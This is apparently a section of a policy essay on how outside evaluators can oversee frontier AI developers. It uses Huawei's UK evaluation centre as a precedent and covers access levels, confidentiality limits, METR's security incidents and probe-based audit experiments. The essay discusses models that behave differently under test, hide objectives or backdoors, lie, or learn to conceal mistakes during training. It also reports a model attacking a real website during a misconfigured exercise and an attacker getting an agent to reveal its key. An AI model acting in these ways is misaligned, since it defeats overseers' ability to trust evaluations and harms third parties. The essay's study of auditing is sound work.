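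Matching weights may also not be enough, because the developer's standing instructions and safety filters affect the answers. Conversely, compressing a model to make it cheaper to run changes the fingerprint even if the answers barely change.

An evaluator with only black-box access can repeat some tests on the public product. Suppose the model refused 180 of 200 dangerous requests during the evaluation, but the public version refuses only 160 of 200 similar requests. The gap of 20 is nearly three times the typical random variation (√(18 + 32) ≈ 7), so something has probably changed. If the results were similar, that would be weaker evidence that nothing had changed, because the two versions could still differ on requests the evaluator did not try.

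### The Board's judgements and Huawei's repairs

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) concluded that the risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". In 2018 the Board reduced this to "only limited assurance", mainly because of the unreliable builds and Huawei's use of outside software that would soon lose its normal support. It repeated that judgement in 2019, when it found no material progress, and in 2020, when it found limited progress. The Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) praised sustained progress on particular faults but found "no overall improvement" towards the quality that the NCSC expected.

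| What Huawei had to fix | End of 2018 | End of 2019 | End of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds that the centre could match to the source code | One product | Eight builds, as a special project for Britain | Eight builds; Huawei had promised this for all official releases of network products sold to Britain from December |
| An old operating system losing normal support in 2020 | No credible plan | 17% of affected circuit boards updated or replaced | 52% updated or replaced, 23% past their supported life, 25% still to do |
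| Critical flaws in fixed-line equipment | Not yet discovered | Patched, but the full rewrite that the NCSC required was unfinished | All fixed, with some code rewritten |
| The way Huawei developed software | $2 billion promised over five years, without a detailed plan | No sign of genuine transformation | No overall improvement in product quality |

Huawei often repaired the faults the centre identified but did not change the process that produced them. Between two versions of its 4G base station software, it cut the number of complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, from 70 to six. The newer version still seemed to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006. When Huawei patched the fixed-line equipment in 2019, it added a command that switched off some of the protections.

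The centre also had to repeat work because Huawei supplied so many versions of its products. In 2019 it analysed five versions of one 5G base station for four phone companies. An AI evaluator would face a similar burden if a developer gave its largest customers different versions of a model.

Huawei (2019) claimed that the Board's 2019 report confirmed its equipment had no backdoors, meaning hidden ways in. The NCSC had said only that it did not believe the defects resulted from Chinese state interference. The NCSC could not have ruled out a backdoor in software that the centre could not match to its source code. Attackers might also get in through ordinary mistakes, without needing a backdoor. But the reports do not show that Huawei's software was worse than its competitors', because the centre examined only Huawei's.

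### Why Britain decided to remove Huawei

On 28 January 2020 the government announced that phone companies could keep using Huawei equipment under restrictions that included continued work by the centre. On 14 July it instead told them to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after 2020 and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. In October 2022 it made the removal a legal requirement.

The centre had not discovered a backdoor in the meantime, and the Board had been publishing its criticisms of Huawei's engineering since 2018. The important change came in May 2020, when the United States tightened its restrictions on supplying Huawei with chips made abroad using American technology. Huawei would have to redesign products around other components. According to the Board, the NCSC feared that neither it nor the centre could provide sufficient assurance for some of the redesigned products. The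 centre had already found in late 2019 that products with replacement parts would require more hardware work, which could limit how many it could examine.

American officials and some MPs in the governing party had also pressed for a ban, so the technical argument may not have been the only reason. But the timing suggests that the government was willing to tolerate known defects while its experts understood the equipment, and became less willing when they expected to understand it less.

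### What Huawei's money did and did not affect

Huawei's funding did not prevent harsh findings. The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British phone companies in 2018. All members of the Board, including Huawei's representatives, agreed to its critical reports from 2018 to 2021, which had no secret annexes. The centre's budget rose by 60 per cent in 2018, partly to pay for a move to new premises.

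Huawei had little to gain from underfunding the centre, because the government treated the centre's work as a condition of using Huawei's equipment. The NCSC also approved the work programme and controlled the staff's security clearances. METR, by contrast, takes no money from Anthropic but depends on the company's consent for access.

Huawei's control over what the centre received did more damage than its control of the money. The source code it supplied stayed incomplete for years. In 2016 the centre reported many of the faults in Huawei's build process. Huawei rejected the findings, which later work confirmed. Huawei also delivered hardware late for 5 of 30 requests in 2019 and 6 of 9 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. The Board was satisfied that the 2020 delays had not harmed the centre's work, but the auditors had been reporting late deliveries for years.

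The centre's independence also depended on documents that Huawei had to sign. Its managing director needed a letter from Huawei delegating authority over money, hiring and purchasing. That letter expired in December 2020, and Huawei was late in replacing it. The same year, a contractual matter limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. The Board did not give details but insisted that no contract or negotiation should restrict that choice.

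Huawei's ownership of the centre also caused a problem that the British safeguards had not covered. In 2019 the United States put Huawei's British company on a trade blacklist, which also covered the centre because it was part of that company. The listing delayed or blocked some of the centre's purchases of testing tools. In November 2020 Huawei moved the centre into a separate company that was not on the list. The Board called this the only way to keep the centre running.

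## Which secrets and security risks justify withholding access

Like Huawei, an AI developer has reason to ask how safe its secrets would be with an outside monitor. It can withhold a secret from the monitor, which reduces what the monitor can discover. It can also share the secret but limit what the monitor publishes, in which case the monitor can still make the discovery but others will find it harder to check.

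### What a developer could lose

The weights are the obvious thing to steal. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) puts the cost of training the most advanced models at tens of millions of dollars. A thief who copied the weights would avoid that cost and could train away the safeguards.

A monitor can work without a copy of the model, but even partial access can reveal how the developer built it. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that the probabilities behind a model's answers can reveal its internal dimensions. Suppose a model turns 5,000 internal numbers into a score for each of 100,000 possible next tokens. The lists of scores can vary in at most 5,000 independent ways, no matter how many lists someone collects. Anyone who collects 6,000 lists and counts those ways learns the model's width of 5,000.

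Training methods are harder to protect because people can remember them. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If a company eight months behind learned its rival's methods, it could match the rival's performance with half the computing power it would otherwise need.

Monitors who work with several companies, as METR does, might unintentionally reveal to one what they learned at another. A researcher who has watched one company abandon a method may look doubtful when another proposes it. METR described its precautions in February 2026. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, gives unreleased models animal codenames such as "playful-panda", and rehearses awkward questions with new staff. It also warns them that saying they don't have access to one model can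 reveal which others they do have access to. These rules guard against careless talk, but researchers will still remember which methods work.

Test transcripts may contain dangerous details, such as the names of particular pathogens or ways to get past a safeguard, so even a developer with no commercial interest in secrecy would have reason to withhold them from the public. Customer records raise a privacy problem, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and few expect an outside evaluator to read these conversations.

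A developer may lose legal privilege over its lawyers' advice by showing it to an evaluator, even if the evaluator promises not to publish it. In American law, however, privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so a company can withhold its lawyers' memo about an escaped agent and still hand over the agent's logs. A company also cannot make everything privileged by hiring investigators through its lawyers. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to disclose a consultant's report on a data breach, even though the bank had hired the consultant through its lawyers.

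Competition law restricts the exchange of prices, launch dates and production plans between rivals, because this information helps them collude. Companies can break the law through a go-between, so a monitor that told one developer when another would release its next model could create legal risk for both developers. METR (2026) puts release dates in its most sensitive category of data. An agreement among developers to slow down might also raise a competition problem, even if the monitor shared no confidential information.

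The following limits would address each concern while leaving the monitor as much freedom as possible.

| Ground | Limit on seeing | Limit on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | No copy of the weights; tests run on the developer's computers | No details that help someone reconstruct the model |
| Training methods | Only methods that bear on the monitor's question | No method that a rival could copy |
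| Leaks through monitors | Nobody works inside two developers at once | No comparison that reveals a rival's methods |
| Hazardous findings | Vetted specialists only | No recipes; delay until the developer has fixed a flaw that attackers could use |
| Customer privacy | Totals and categories, unless customers consent | Nothing that could identify a person |
| Legal privilege | No lawyers' advice, but full access to the facts | No separate limit, because the monitor has not seen the advice |
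| Competition law | Little reason for any | No prices, launch dates or production plans, in public or in private to a rival |

Only hazardous findings give a developer a strong reason to withhold a conclusion about risk, and usually only until it has fixed the safeguard. The other grounds justify removing details. The exclusions Anthropic and METR agreed on fit this pattern, except that model architecture is sometimes directly relevant to the question.

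### When the evaluator is the weak point

The first of the two security incidents that METR disclosed on 31 August 2026 began in March. A METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, with a web page that should have required a Google login. The researcher had relied on AI to write the software, and a flaw in it silently disabled the login. An attacker found the page, got one of the agents to reveal its access key, and used the key for three weeks to run public models, spending about $600,000 in credits that a developer had given METR. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use so much text that a surge looked normal, and because the key had no spending limit.

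In May, attackers who seemed to want money, and perhaps access to the most advanced models, tried to trick METR's staff and searched its public systems for flaws. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a route into a database of unpublished results. The database should have held nothing sensitive, but it contained some output from restricted models. An independent security researcher reported the flaw. The attackers had tried the same route in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or read anything private.

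A security consultant checked METR's findings on the March theft. The consultant works for METR, but METR had little to gain from voluntarily disclosing the theft. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones.

METR had published its safeguards only weeks before the March theft. They included approved devices and strict logins, which did not protect a key on a server outside METR's systems. But METR's internal access restrictions limited the damage. The researcher had no access to sensitive material, so the stolen key gave access only to models that anyone could use.

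The incidents are a good reason to keep secrets on the developer's own machines, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with their embedded teams. They are a weaker reason to exclude evaluators, because a file that stays on Anthropic's systems cannot leak through METR's servers. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives Anthropic's 2025 workforce as 1,300, so six evaluators would have increased it by less than 0.5%. This percentage understates the risk because evaluators may later work with rivals, though employees also move to rivals.

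Evaluators' mistakes can also harm people outside the test. Willison (2026), in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, quotes OpenAI's account of a hacking exercise run by Irregular, a security company that tests OpenAI's models. Irregular meant to cut the models off from the internet but misconfigured the environment. The exercise's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model attacked the real one. Running such tests at the developer would not be enough to prevent this, since OpenAI's own isolation failed in the Hugging Face breach.

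### Experiments on what auditors need

How much a restriction hinders a monitor depends on what the monitor is trying to find out. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits using small neural networks, called probes, as the auditors. A larger probe represented an auditor with more computing power. The researchers ran every combination of access, number of answers and probe size 64 times.

For the tasks on swapped answers and lies, the score is the chance that a probe rates a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

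| | Unequal treatment | Swapped answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Question** | How far apart are a model's average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the model's answer to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| **Models examined** | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models, from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba |
| **Effect of deeper access** | Error fell by 0.01 to 0.03 | Score rose from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | The first visible layer added 0.13 on average; each further layer added 0.01 or less |
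| **Effect of more answers** | Error fell by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Helped up to about 100 per model, mainly with deeper access | Added about 0.17 without internal layers and 0.06 with them |
| **Effect of a larger probe** | Error fell by 0.02 to 0.10 | Rarely helped | Added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

To detect unequal treatment, an auditor mainly needs enough of a model's outputs, because unequal treatment is a difference between two averages of those outputs. But more data could not replace access for detecting swapped answers. A probe that saw only the model's yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, regardless of the probe's size or how many answers it had.

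The lie detectors fell in between. They scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no view of the internal layers, and 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and a view of the layer nearest the output. On average, then, 30 times as much data did not quite make up for not seeing that layer. With both the layer and 3,000 transcripts, they scored 0.98. For one of the four models, Mistral's, more data could replace the missing layers.

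These results suggest that a developer could sometimes offer access to one internal layer, or many more answers, instead of full access. But the experiments differed greatly from an audit of OpenAI or Anthropic. The small classifiers each used only five numbers as input and were trained on artificial data. The probes were trained on examples already labelled honest or dishonest, and no evaluator has such a list for a new model's real deceptions. The language models in those examples lied because the researchers had told them to. When the probes were tested on new kinds of lie, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind some of them did no better than guessing. Deeper access sometimes made the drop worse, probably because the probes had learned features specific to the lies in their training data.

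Goyal and colleagues also did not test access to weights, training data or company records. For evidence on such access, they cite a 2025 auditing game, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and challenged others to find it. Participants with the weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model did not. The game does not show whether the weights or the data mattered more. The participants also knew there was something to find, which a real evaluator would not know.

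### Matching access to risk

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access that a developer could choose from according to the risk. At AL1, evaluators question the model from outside, including versions without safeguards, and receive basic facts about its training and precautions. This may be enough for a minor update. AL2 suits a model that is much more capable than the previous one. It also gives evaluators the probabilities behind the model's answers and the results from its safety filters, and lets them train the model further on their own data. AL3 adds the model's full internal activity, a breakdown of its training data and complete internal test reports, and suits a release that depends on the evaluators' findings.

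Even AL1 gives evaluators at least the 20 business days set out in the European code. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues thought leading developers could clearly provide AL2 and that doing so was unlikely to create significant security risks. At that time, no outside evaluator had tried AL3's white-box methods on a closed model, though Goodfire may since have done so at OpenAI.

They also doubt that one kind of access can replace another. For example, an evaluator who can only question the model may miss a backdoor, even after reading all the training data. Goyal and colleagues are more optimistic about substitution, but their swapped-answer test gives reason to doubt it. A developer that offers extra data instead of access to the model's internals should therefore have to show that the data is an adequate substitute for the question being investigated.

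### Clean rooms and query limits

One way AI developers could adapt the arms inspectors' managed access is to use a clean room, where an evaluator reads sensitive material on a system that blocks copying, screenshots and outside connections and records everything the evaluator does. For the most sensitive items, the evaluator has to come to a secure room at the company's headquarters. Gomez and colleagues propose this for a developer's internal auditors, partly on the model of the "clean teams" that handle rivals' confidential data in competition cases, but it would work just as well for outsiders. A clean room can stop an evaluator from taking a dataset or a model, but it can't stop them from remembering a training technique simple enough to describe in one sentence.

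A developer can also limit how long evaluators have access and how many questions they ask. Apollo Research had rate-limited access to the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 2025. Such limits make it harder to extract a model's secrets in bulk, but the developer has to count tokens, not just questions. A model produces a new list of scores for every token it writes, so one very long answer could reveal the width of the model described earlier. The developer could instead release a summary of the probabilities, as Goyal and colleagues did when they gave their lie detectors eight numbers for each reply. Tight limits also make rare behaviour harder to find.

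### Hiding the model and the test from each other

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. If a developer sees the questions, it may train its next model on them, even by accident, and a good result would then mean little. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen's cars, which detected the official emissions test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, and ran their pollution controls properly only during the test. They call this a problem of mutual privacy, because each side needs something the other wants to hide.

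A secure enclave, a protected part of a chip whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read, might let an evaluator test a model without either side revealing its secrets. The developer loads its model and the evaluator loads its questions, both in encrypted form. Both parties check that the chip is running the program they agreed on, which releases only the score. But an early demonstration handled only a standard benchmark and still revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues thought such tools still needed to become faster and easier to use before developers could rely on them for very large models.

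Enclaves also suit only tests that someone can write in advance. The Hugging Face investigators could hardly have written a test for falsified records before they arrived. Keeping methods secret can also make testing less effective. After METR's predecessor tested an early Anthropic model, Anthropic's staff said they could have helped it find more concerning behaviour if they had known its methods.

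### Questions about conversations that nobody reads

Anthropic has tested a way for outsiders to study customers' conversations without reading them. In a pilot that Anthropic (2026) described in August, teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May. A researcher writes a question, such as what kind of guidance the user wants. Claude answers it for every conversation, and the system groups similar answers. The researcher sees only a description of each group and its share of the total. The results omit groups with too few users or conversations.

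Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that specialists at Imperial College London tested the privacy protection by spending two weeks trying to identify users from the results. They could not identify any, but they did work out that one group was using a particular open-source program.

The limits on publishing were narrow. Anthropic could review the work for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and anything that would help people misuse Claude, but it could not block a finding because it was embarrassing. For each team, it altered or removed between 1.8 and 3.3 per cent of the groups it reviewed, mostly because they described ways around its safeguards, and it told the researchers why. It also dropped all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that poor wording had made them misleading.

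However, the researchers had to trust Claude's reading of the conversations. Anthropic warns that if someone asks Claude to criticise a conversation in which it behaved well, it will find a fault anyway. Such errors are hard to catch because nobody can open the conversations. The teams practised on public chats that they could read, but real use of Claude was different enough that some questions that had worked on the public chats produced misleading groups.

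Requiring a minimum number of users protects individuals, but it also makes the method poor at finding rare and serious misuse. If the minimum were 50, for example, the results would omit a group of ten people seeking help with a pathogen. The method can still show how people commonly use a model.

### Testing the claim that training did not reward concealment

Suppose a developer claims that training did not reward its model for concealment. Much of modern training scores a model's attempts at tasks and makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. If an attempt that hides a mistake scores better than one that admits it, the model learns to hide mistakes. Apollo Research is testing a related claim at OpenAI, that training did not encourage subversion. An evaluator could test the claim about concealment with the following evidence.

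| Evidence needed | Sensitivity | Least intrusive means | What the evaluator could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete list of training runs | Medium: shows the number and timing of projects | A numbered list without descriptions, checked on site against computing records | Whether any runs were missing |
| The rules for scoring attempts | High: part of the training method | Reading on site, without copying | Whether any rule favoured hiding mistakes |
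| How the scoring system behaves | Medium, if only scores come out | The evaluator submits its own examples and receives the scores | The results in full |
| Real attempts and their scores | High: includes raw reasoning and internal tasks | A random sample in a clean room | Counts and paraphrased examples |
| Checkpoints | High: unreleased models | A set number of questions to each, through the developer's interface | How often each checkpoint hid mistakes |
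| Accounts from the staff who ran the training | Medium to high: may reveal weaknesses | Private interviews | Facts confirmed by other evidence |

The evaluator can learn a lot from the scores alone, without reading any of the developer's code. Suppose it writes 400 pairs of attempts, where both attempts in a pair contain the same mistake but one admits it and the other hides it. If hiding the mistake didn't affect the score, the attempt that hides it would score higher about 200 times, give or take 10. If it scores higher 260 times, the scoring system almost certainly gives higher scores for hiding mistakes in examples like these.

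A result near 200 would be less informative, because the model's real attempts may look quite different from the evaluator's examples. The evaluator would then need the random sample of real attempts, even though that sample is more sensitive. The evaluator would also need the scoring rules to check whether the developer had penalised suspicious-looking reasoning, which can teach a model to misbehave without writing down its plans.

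An evaluator needs the full list of training runs to verify a developer's claim that it did not reward concealment, because a single missing run could contain such a reward. Without the list, the evaluator could report only that it found no such reward in the runs it saw. The list is less sensitive than most of the other evidence. A developer may regard the size of its training runs as a trade secret, but a numbered list can leave the size out.
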